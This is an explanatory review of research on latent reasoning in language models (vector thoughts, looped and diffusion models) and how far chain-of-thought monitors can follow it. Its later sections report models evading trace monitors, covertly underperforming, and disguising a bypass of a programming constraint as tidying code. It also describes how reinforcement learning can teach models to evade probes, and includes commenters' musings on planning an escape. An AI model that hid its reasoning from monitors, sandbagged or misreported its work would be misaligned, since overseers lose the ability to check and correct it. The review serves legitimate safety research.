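An ordinary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 60,000 layer steps in sequence, but its longest unread stretch is 60 steps, because the result must then pass through a token that someone can read. Attending to vectors stored at earlier positions does not lengthen the stretch, since information in them can only move up through the layers. If 1,000 vector thoughts replaced the tokens, the unread stretch would be 60,060 steps.

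Layers differ in how much they compute, so Sheffield and colleagues count elementary operations instead. For a standard transformer they get roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each vector and S the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from addition, since adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Four loops raise it to 19,680 and six vector thoughts to 34,440. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

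Writing readable text does not reset the count of unread steps if the model also passes vectors forward. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each input combines the token just written with the top-layer vector that produced it. The trace looks like any other, but a trace of 1,000 tokens contains a path of about 60,000 sequential steps that never has to pass through text. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that the total number of sequential steps is no greater than in ordinary decoding, but in an ordinary model those steps would have passed through text 1,000 times.

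A small change to a looped model can have a similar effect. Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting different loops share their stored vectors to save memory. The first loop at a new position could then read what the last loop computed at an earlier position, so the stretch of computation that never passes through text would grow with every token.

Engels and colleagues put DiffusionGemma's depth at no more than 608,016 operations if the vectors it carries between passes don't count as readable. That is 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model from which Google DeepMind adapted it. If the vectors do count as readable, the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 passes, and its usual depth may be about a third of that figure.

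Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure, because limiting each vector to its eight most probable tokens did not reduce the model's scores. Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as deep, because blended embeddings have no counterpart in training text. They count diffusion models that pass on only a draft as shallow, but suspect that those drafts would still be harder to follow than an ordinary trace, because the whole block can change at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that a readable snapshot of a computation need not explain how the computation works.

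### How much a vector can carry

Opaque serial depth measures how long a model can compute without writing, but not how much information it can pass from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can store 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as almost 4,000 tokens.

The comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because a model may use little of a vector's capacity. Many slightly different vectors lead to the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt their model's stored attention vectors with an error of about 1%, the most probable next token stayed the same at 99.88% of positions. They also added a little random noise to the returning vector during training, which discourages the model from relying on tiny differences.

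The test on DiffusionGemma gives a rough idea of how much information one model needs. With a vocabulary of 100,000, eight tokens and a sixteen-bit probability for each take about 260 bits. That is far more than one token can carry, but less than half a percent of 65,536 bits. However, DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, and Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning, could produce vectors that are much harder to interpret.

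Reasoning can be unreadable even when each step carries little information. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a method called abstract chain of thought, in which a model learns to reason with extra tokens that have no assigned meaning. Each token carries about as little information as a word, but nobody knows what it stands for, so the researchers count these tokens as unread steps.

### What the vectors add to accuracy

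Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table shows Coconut's results on grade-school maths and on logic puzzles that require planning. The token counts include the vectors.

| Method | Maths | Tokens | Logic puzzles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Same training stages, no vectors | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
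| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

The vectors clearly helped on maths, although written reasoning did better. On logic puzzles, where the result looks more impressive, a model that went through the same training stages without any vectors did almost as well. Most of that improvement seems to come from gradually removing the written steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*. When they repeated the experiments and cut the latent reasoning short, the models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles, even with no vectors. They then trained single models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three methods had the same training data. Coconut's vectors gave no advantage over answering immediately on the logic puzzles, which counts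 against Hao and colleagues' suggestion that Coconut solves them by using its vectors to search several routes at once. On maths, written reasoning beat Coconut's vectors by 19 percentage points with GPT-2 and by 29 with Llama-3.2-1B.

A later method, CODI, did better on maths. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes it as a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to match its internal vectors to those of a version that reasons in writing. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication on Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 56.0% with about 13 tokens and vectors, while written reasoning scored 59.4% with about 30 tokens. The gap grew to 20 points when one model was trained to answer in all three ways.

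These written solutions are only 25 to 30 tokens long, while a current reasoning model may write thousands. The experiments show that six vectors can replace part of a very short trace in a small model, but they provide little evidence about whether vectors could replace a long one.

### Results from larger training runs

Geiping and colleagues trained their looped model on 800 billion tokens, far more than anyone used for Coconut. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on looping, the model improved on reasoning tasks with up to 50 loops. At 50 loops, it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model, though it was not necessarily as capable. Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept.

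The full-bandwidth transformer allows a cleaner comparison, because Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary models on the same kind of data. All their models have about a billion parameters. These scores are from after instruction tuning, a shorter training stage that uses examples of how to respond to requests.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
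|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Harder maths | 46.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

When trained on the same number of tokens, the full-bandwidth model did better than the ordinary one on every test, but its training took more computation. Three-quarters of its training batches went through the model once and the rest three times, so the average was 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 passes. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens, which would probably score somewhere between the two ordinary models in the table. Against that model, the vectors seem to help with maths, while the programming results are roughly what the extra computation would have produced without them. The differences are also small. On the harder maths test, the full-bandwidth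 model solved only eight more of the 500 problems than the trillion-token model.

Once the model is trained, returning the vector adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. Processing the prompt twice before answering raised the model's score on grade-school maths to 73.1%.

Before instruction tuning, a version trained on 200 billion tokens often wrote shorter reasoning with the returning vectors than without them. Wang and colleagues think the vectors held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have written down. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples spelled out every step. If Wang and colleagues are right, a model like this could leave out steps that a monitor needs even if its developer never penalises length.

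In *Hidden Decoding at Scale*, Aiwei Liu and colleagues (2026) try to add latent computation at a much larger scale. They expand the sequence the model processes while leaving its main network unchanged. The gains grew as they expanded the sequence further, and they consider the method practical for frontier-scale models.

### Why these models are hard to train

Ordinary pretraining is fast because the text already exists, so a transformer can process every position at once. If each input also contains the previous position's top-layer vector, each position has to wait for the one before it, and a text of 8,192 tokens takes 8,192 passes in sequence instead of one. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) identifies the same problem in a design that passes on a vector from one of the upper layers. Coconut needs seven passes for six vectors, which is manageable, but the same method would be very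 slow for thousands of vectors.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with an approximation. They first run the model over the whole text in the ordinary way. On the second pass, each position receives the vector that the previous position produced on the first pass. On the third, it receives the previous position's updated vector, so three passes link each position to the two before it. To save computation, they used this method only towards the end of pretraining.

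This was not certain to work, because a model in use may feed its vector back thousands of times. A test model trained with at most two passes became unstable when it fed its vectors back more times than that. Giving just 3% of the batches a third pass kept it stable for at least 30 rounds. Wang and colleagues do not know exactly why three passes are enough. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) proposes another way to train such models in parallel.

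These models are also harder to train with reinforcement learning. Training often has to calculate how likely the current model is to produce a trace that a slightly older version wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this for the whole trace in one pass. A model that feeds its vectors back into itself has to work through the trace again token by token, because its vectors would differ from the older version's. Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the older version's vectors, which introduces errors, or approximating the new ones with a few parallel passes. They have not tried either in reinforcement learning, which leaves a large gap in the evidence because current models learn to reason at length that way.

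Giving up text also means giving up much of what a model learned in pretraining. There are plenty of written solutions to imitate, but no collection of examples of good reasoning in vectors. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual stages and trained Coconut on vectors from the start, it scored 14.4% on maths, slightly worse than a model that answered immediately. Coconut therefore needed written reasoning to learn to reason in vectors. Hao told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Coconut might have done better if it had been trained to reason in vectors from the beginning, instead of starting as a standard language model.

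Vectors seem to work better when they resemble the model's ordinary input. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested latent reasoning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found it much more effective in models that use the same embeddings for input and output tokens. In such a model, the top-layer vector tends to lie near the embedding of some token, so it resembles ordinary input when fed back. Wang and colleagues' model also shares embeddings, though they did not test whether this is necessary.

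Looped models largely avoid the training problem. Each position repeats its own layers without needing the final result from the position before, so training can still process a whole text at once. But *LoopCoder-v2* points out that when the model runs, each loop makes the user wait longer, and that standard software stores a separate set of attention vectors for each loop, so four loops need four times the memory for these vectors. On the other hand, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that loops take up no room in the context window, unlike written tokens and Coconut's vectors.

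Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang report that the open looped models are still few and small, and that most have only been pretrained. Some reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped too, but outsiders cannot check its architecture.

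## How much of latent reasoning can still be read

A developer whose model reasons in vectors has no written trace of those steps but can still record the vectors. Researchers have several tools for getting information out of these vectors, and have tried them mostly on small versions of Coconut and CODI, which replace a short written solution with six vectors.

### Three tools and their limits

The simplest tool is the logit lens, or vocabulary projection. It takes the step that normally turns a model's top-layer vector into token probabilities and applies it to a vector that the model passes on instead of writing a token:

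token probabilities = softmax(W · z)

Here z is the vector (after some rescaling), W is the matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher reads the most probable tokens. This method needs no training, but it shows only single tokens, which are often enough to express a number but not an idea such as "nobody will check this file".

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property, which can be something no single word expresses. But someone has to think of the property and label the examples, and the probe may instead learn to detect something that merely accompanies the property in those examples.

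The third approach is to train another model to turn vectors into text. SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI, has a decoder that learns to write each step of a solution from the corresponding vector. The text is easy to read but may not reflect what the vector contains. In one test, a model received a problem about delivering newspapers, with the correct answer, 193, as a hint. It answered 193, but the decoder produced the step "1980-198=1710", which is wrong and unrelated to the problem. The model may have just copied the hint, but the decoder would still produce an equation because it has only learned to write equations.

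None of these tools can show whether the model uses the information they find. To learn that, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

### Recovering the steps of a maths problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked a Coconut model built on GPT-2 how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The logit lens showed 30 as the most probable token at one position, then 40 and finally 70 at later positions. The tokens 3 and 10 ranked high just before the 30, and 5 and 8 just before the 40. Together, these tokens look like an ordinary solution in compressed form.

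They automated this reading. Starting from the answer, their program looks for each step's numbers among the ten most probable tokens at earlier positions. It found the standard solution in 54% of the problems that this model answered correctly. The figure rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when a step could also use numbers taken straight from the question. Under the same rules, it found a solution in 65% to 71% of correct answers from three other models: CODI on GPT-2, and both methods on Llama-3.2-1B. When steps could not take numbers straight from the question, the range fell to 8% to 17%, because these models' vectors mostly held the results of calculations and not the numbers used in them.

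Luck alone doesn't explain these matches, because when the program searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length, it found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases.

A monitor would not have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover steps without it. If a vector shows 30, their second program lists the ways of getting 30 from the available numbers, such as 3 × 10. It then changes a number in the question, say from 3 crosswords to 6, and checks whether the vector now shows 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program recovered a full solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three did. Its recovery rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. The method therefore works worst on the answers an overseer would most want to investigate, although a failure to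 find a solution could itself be a warning.

The test covered only 460 problems, chosen because every number in them was distinct and fitted into one token. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model reduced Coconut's recovery rate by up to 49 points but made little difference to CODI's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that both methods train models on written solutions, which may be why the vectors resemble them. They do not claim that the models use the recovered steps.

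### Steering the answer

Chang and colleagues go further and conclude that latent vectors are faithful, steerable encodings of reasoning. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they found that a linear map could bring a latent vector much closer to the vector the model has at the end of the matching written step. They compared this only with using no map. A map trained on vectors from the end of the question might have done nearly as well, since the question already determines the steps.

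They also changed the vectors and counted how many answers changed.

| Change to the latent vectors | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace them all with vectors from another problem | 2.5% |

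Chang and colleagues emphasise the third and fourth rows, which show that editing a single vector can steer the answer. But almost nine in ten answers stayed the same when the model had no latent vectors, and nearly all stayed the same when it had vectors from the wrong problem. When written reasoning was replaced with reasoning from another problem, 95% of answers changed. An edit can therefore push the model towards a different answer even if the vectors usually have little effect on its choice.

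Methods based on these edits improved accuracy in every case, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain amounts to about 24 of the 1,319 problems in the standard grade-school test. The accuracies listed for choosing the methods' settings are identical to the main test results, so it is unclear whether Chang and colleagues kept the problems used to choose the settings separate from the test problems.

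### The same patterns without latent reasoning

A pattern in the vectors is better evidence of latent reasoning if it disappears in a model that cannot reason that way. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) built such a model from GPT-2 in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. This control went through the same training stages as Coconut, but it received fixed "pause" tokens, whose values it had learned in training, instead of having its last vector fed back in. It had extra positions to compute in, but no vector passed from the top layer back to the bottom.

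On logic puzzles, Hao and colleagues had seen Coconut spread probability over several possible next steps and then concentrate it on those that led to the goal. They interpreted this as a search through many routes at once. The control showed the same pattern, while a version of Coconut that kept the feedback loop but mixed up the training stages showed the reverse.

The maths results were similar. The control solved only 26.4% of the problems, while CODI solved 41.8%, but the control's vectors were more readable. The logit lens found correct intermediate results in them more often than in CODI's.

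Aswal and colleagues then removed the extra positions.

| Model | Logic puzzles, with and without | Maths, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |

The vectors clearly mattered for Coconut and CODI on maths. The third model did better without them, perhaps because its mixed training had left it able to write out solutions.

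Another test gave the same picture. The researchers ran a model on one problem and then on a different one, but in the second run they put back the latent vectors from the first. If this restores the first answer, the vectors must carry information that affects it. They measured

recovery = 1 − (difference from the first run after putting the vectors back) / (difference before)

If the difference falls from 4 to 1, recovery is 0.75. On maths, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, restoring all the latent vectors brought back the first answer more effectively than restoring the question did. On logic puzzles, restoring the latent vectors had almost no effect.

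Even so, removing the vectors may exaggerate how much they help on maths. A model that has always had six vectors may do badly without them only because it never learned to answer that way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem with the models they had trained to answer in all three ways. In these models, Coconut's vectors gave almost no advantage over answering immediately, even on maths, where they lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on GPT-2 and raised it by 0.9 on Llama. CODI's vectors raised accuracy by 5.9 points on GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 on Llama.

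Aswal and colleagues describe the influence of latent vectors as a matter of degree, because greatly amplifying certain directions in the vectors changed some answers even on logic puzzles. They object to treating a readable pattern as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Chang and colleagues tested whether edits affect the answer, but had no control like the pause-token model to show that the readable content comes from latent reasoning.

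### Catching a model that relies on a hint

A pattern that reliably predicts the behaviour a monitor is looking for may be enough, even without an explanation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* with four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers immediately, one that writes out its reasoning, and two that use the latent-reasoning methods CODI and SIM-CoT.

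Each question was asked with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020", and the hint was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the correct answer only with the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. It could not simply flag every matching answer, because the model might have found the correct answer by itself.

Some of the models hardly used the hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them to use the hints and saved copies during training. This let them compare monitors at many rates of reliance on the hints. By the end of training, for example, CODI's accuracy on maths was 54.4% without the hint and 94.5% with it.

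They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5. They trained monitors on one set of maths problems and one of common-sense questions, then tested them on similar questions and on a different dataset of each kind. Each pair in the table gives the figure for similar questions, calculated from the reported changes, followed by the figure for the different dataset.

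| Model and what the monitor reads | Maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: the text | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| CODI: the answer only | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.64 |
| CODI: the answer and logit-lens tokens | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: the answer and decoder text | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.63 |
| Written reasoning: probe | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI: probe | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
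| SIM-CoT: probe | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |
| Immediate answer: probe | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.88 |

Written reasoning helped on maths because when models relied on the hint, their answer often contradicted their reasoning. One model wrote that 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. On common-sense questions, where a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option, the answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of others. When Ferreira and colleagues created more mismatches by swapping in reasoning from random questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

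On similar maths problems, the logit lens recovered most of what the monitor lost when CODI stopped writing out its reasoning. Most of that gain disappeared on a different dataset. The logit lens didn't help on common-sense questions, where the tokens were mostly uninformative and SIM-CoT's decoder produced some version of "People ..." for every vector.

The probes did best overall, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. However, these probes read the vectors at the answer, not the latent reasoning, and they worked just as well on the model that answered immediately, without intermediate reasoning. The result is encouraging for detecting reliance on a hint, but it provides little evidence about whether an overseer could follow a hidden plan. Separate probes that read only the reasoning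 vectors found some of the same signal, though generally less of it on common-sense questions.

It matters what a monitor has learned to detect, because its accuracy can drop on a different dataset. The probe on SIM-CoT fell almost to chance on questions about social situations, and a developer who had tested it only on familiar questions would have had no warning.

### Reading the drafts of a diffusion model

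DiffusionGemma is a better test than six-vector models in one respect, because Google DeepMind built it from a full-sized Gemma 4 model and released it for general use. Engels and colleagues found that it needed only a few tokens' worth of information from each vector it carried between passes, and then checked whether those tokens made sense.

The analysis covered every token to which the model gave more than a 3% probability at some position, across 800 real user prompts. Even on the earliest passes, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the final text. The test for resemblance was generous, since it accepted the 50 nearest neighbours of each of the 21 tokens in that range. Still, most of what passes between drafts seems to be guesses about the wording.

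The final text can still hide how the model got there. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some attempts, the model wrote the 3 in its drafts, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 never appeared in the final text.

The order of the text can mislead too. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, the model gave 9 in an early draft. It then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In the final text, the reasoning looks like a justification written after the answer, although it had determined the answer. An overseer could see what happened in both cases by reading the drafts, but there may be a dozen or more for each block of text.

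On an adapted set of Guan and colleagues' tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, even though its traces were shorter. It probably helped that long answers take many blocks and that the reasoning has to pass from one block to the next through finished text. The tests left out open misconduct because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one environment that would have measured it.

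### Looped models that still write a trace

A looped model can write a normal trace while doing more unseen work before each token, so it may leave more out of the trace. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested this on two of ByteDance's Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They ran the same trained models with the usual four loops and with six and eight.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor read the trace and judged whether it showed the model relying on this information. The researchers also ran each task with instructions telling the model to hide that reliance.

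Under a direct instruction to conceal it, the smaller model became less monitorable on three tasks as the number of loops increased.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The larger model also became less monitorable on these tasks, while the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Changes in accuracy and trace length did not fully explain the drop. In some examples, the model with more loops treated the user's guess as a check on its own answer, or did not mention it.

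Extra loops might reduce monitorability because the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But the decline appeared when the model was instructed to hide something, so the extra computation may simply have made it better at following that instruction. Six and eight loops are also more than these models normally use.

The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were generally less monitorable. This comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and in how their developers trained them to respond. Still, it is a reason not to assume that looping alone explains the lower monitorability OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

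### From small models to frontier systems

The encouraging results come from Coconut and CODI, whose vectors were especially likely to be readable. Both models learned from written solutions, usually two or three steps long, and much of their reasoning consisted of numbers with their own tokens. A model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining would be less likely to imitate written steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe doubt that the logit lens would work as well on it.

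Early evidence suggests that Dilgren and Wiegreffe are right. They cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that models trained from scratch to reason in vectors searched several routes at once on logic puzzles, while models converted from ordinary ones did not. The failure to find such a search in Coconut may therefore reflect how developers trained it, not a limit of latent reasoning. They also cite Liang and Pan, who found that CODI's vectors stopped showing the intermediate results on longer chains of steps. Another group found that the logit lens became less meaningful in a looped model as the number of loops increased.

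Larger models do not necessarily rely more on their latent vectors. Chang and colleagues' models were up to 60 times larger than GPT-2, but removing their vectors changed few answers. Being able to read these vectors is therefore weak evidence that we could read the vectors of a later model that relies on them for thousands of steps.

Reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read, just as it can change the wording of a trace. None of the Coconut and CODI models in these studies had been through the long reinforcement learning used to train frontier models. If a developer also used a probe's output as part of the reward, the model could learn to evade the probe, as Baker and colleagues' models learned to evade a monitor that read text. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to evade probes.

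Most of these studies used fairly crude tools, though. Engels and colleagues suggest that newer methods for turning vectors into text may help where the logit lens fails, but nobody has yet shown that they work on long latent reasoning.

Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma got worse when they replaced each vector with only a few readable tokens. This may be the most useful method to carry over to a frontier system, and a developer could run the same test on any model that passes vectors forward. If performance falls, the model is using something the tokens do not capture. If it holds up, the developer still has to check that the tokens mean what they appear to mean, as with any written trace.

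## Models that need less written reasoning

A trace can become less useful to a monitor even when the model writes plain English and sends no vectors back to its lower layers. Hard tasks force a model to write out its steps, but how hard a task is depends on the model. Suppose that finding a way to cheat on a programming test takes 150 successive steps. A model with 100 layers that uses one layer per step has to write something down before it can finish. A later model with the same 100 layers may have learned to do two steps per layer, or to recognise the trick from training. It then needs at most 75 layers and can start cheating without writing anything first.

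The later model's trace can still look fine. It might contain a sensible plan for the code and even mention the cheating, but only because the model tends to write such things down.

Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety argument that takes this into account. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought adds. If the first part fails, a better monitor for the trace doesn't help, because the model can do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning.

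### Testing models with reasoning switched off

Researchers can measure this ability by making a model answer immediately. They often summarise the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports time horizons that the UK AI Security Institute measured on competition maths problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had one of 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

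*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a broader test by outside researchers, who compared Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks. They checked that Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the benchmarks and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher, but the gains varied widely between benchmarks.

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
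|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The first row is most relevant to the argument about layers, because each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Astra made no mistakes, even with ten lookups in a row. But it failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which also involve many dependent steps.

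These results are hard to turn into a single time horizon. The usual method fits a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the curve is nearly flat. Fitting it to the short-answer tasks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers found this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them. That lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They believe the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with their earlier estimate of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

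One commenter objected that the upper limit comes from the assumption, not the data, and that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours. This seems right, since adding three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten roughly doubles the estimate. The lower limit is more secure, and it is already notable given that the same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

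However, a model that succeeds half the time is unreliable. If a scheme had five unwritten steps that each worked half the time, and the steps were independent and could not be retried, it would succeed about 3% of the time. When the researchers required 80% success, Astra's horizon was only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included.

The researchers also tried adding irrelevant text to the prompt. When they put the numbers 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra text gives the model more positions in which to compute in parallel. The method helped little on most of the other tasks, and made Astra worse at one.

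Scores with reasoning "off" can measure different things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports first-hand results on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% when it could carry forward its own notes and 96.7% when its hidden reasoning state was preserved between requests. A model that keeps notes can still work things out in writing, so neither figure shows what Astra can do in one forward pass. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra's Silent Reasoning Is Rattling OpenAI's Own Safety Team*, a blog post from a software company, also claims that Astra scored highly on very hard benchmarks without a visible trace. That claim is weak evidence without the original result and a description of the set-up.

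### The fall in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI reports that Astra's traces are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. It used Guan and colleagues' tests, with a few additions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol act as the monitor. When the monitor read only the trace, its average g-mean² was lower for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. The score was also generally lower for Astra when the monitor saw both the trace and the actions.

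When the monitor saw only actions and final answers, Astra scored higher than Sol. Part of the difference is a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged a hint that had influenced them. But in another test, which involved leaking confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid the figures less skilfully.

Most of the fall in monitorability comes from shorter traces. At the same effort setting, Astra writes much less reasoning than Sol and more often writes none. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in long traces and 40% in short ones. If 80% of a model's traces are long, the monitor catches 80% of cases overall. If only 30% are long, it catches 55%, even though its catch rate for each length is unchanged.

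OpenAI therefore compared the two models at matched lengths. In three of the tests, including one with an impossible programming task, the gap largely closed among longer traces. It remained in two others, one involving destructive actions and one that gave the model a patient's opinion about a health question. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Astra also remained somewhat harder to monitor among short traces for the impossible programming task, where it tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint.

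The two models can still differ in other ways when their traces are matched by length. Because Astra writes less at each effort setting, a comparison at equal length often pairs Astra at high effort with Sol at lower effort. Astra may also do more unwritten reasoning between sentences. The comparison shows how much a monitor can learn from a trace of a given length, but not why Astra writes shorter traces.

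### Does the danger stop where writing begins?

In other tests, OpenAI told the models to do something forbidden without alerting a monitor. When monitors could read only the trace, Astra evaded them far more successfully than Sol did. Monitors that also had access to its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage, although OpenAI's production system did not always treat it as urgent. Deliberate underperformance was harder to detect, because failing on purpose can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming.

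Astra failed to hide long reasoning. When the secret task was a maths problem that needed at least a thousand tokens of output, a monitor with full access always detected the task. On this basis, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, disputes this, arguing that a harmful task may require a written trace without requiring an incriminating one. Someone plotting a revolution can make good use of a notebook even if the secret police read it, as long as the notes look innocent, such as train times and food prices. OpenAI's maths test does not rule this out, because the maths stood out from the unrelated programming work around it, whereas planning how to misuse a server might look much like planning how to maintain it.

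The boundary also moves as models improve. If Astra can do in one pass what Sol had to write out, more tasks now count as "lower reasoning tasks" than a generation earlier. Readers of the time-horizon estimate disagreed about how serious this already is. One argued that a person can wonder how to escape, and which harmless-looking actions might help, in even four minutes of thought, and that an agent could do this repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning or for evading really good monitors, if companies are moderately competent. Both treat minutes of human work as minutes of scheming, but this conversion is loose because the model does better at competition maths than at KenKen puzzles, so its abilities don't closely match what people find easy.

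### The reported architecture

Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers more than once before each token. The outlet cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development as saying that the technique makes less of the model's thinking visible. The outlet added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

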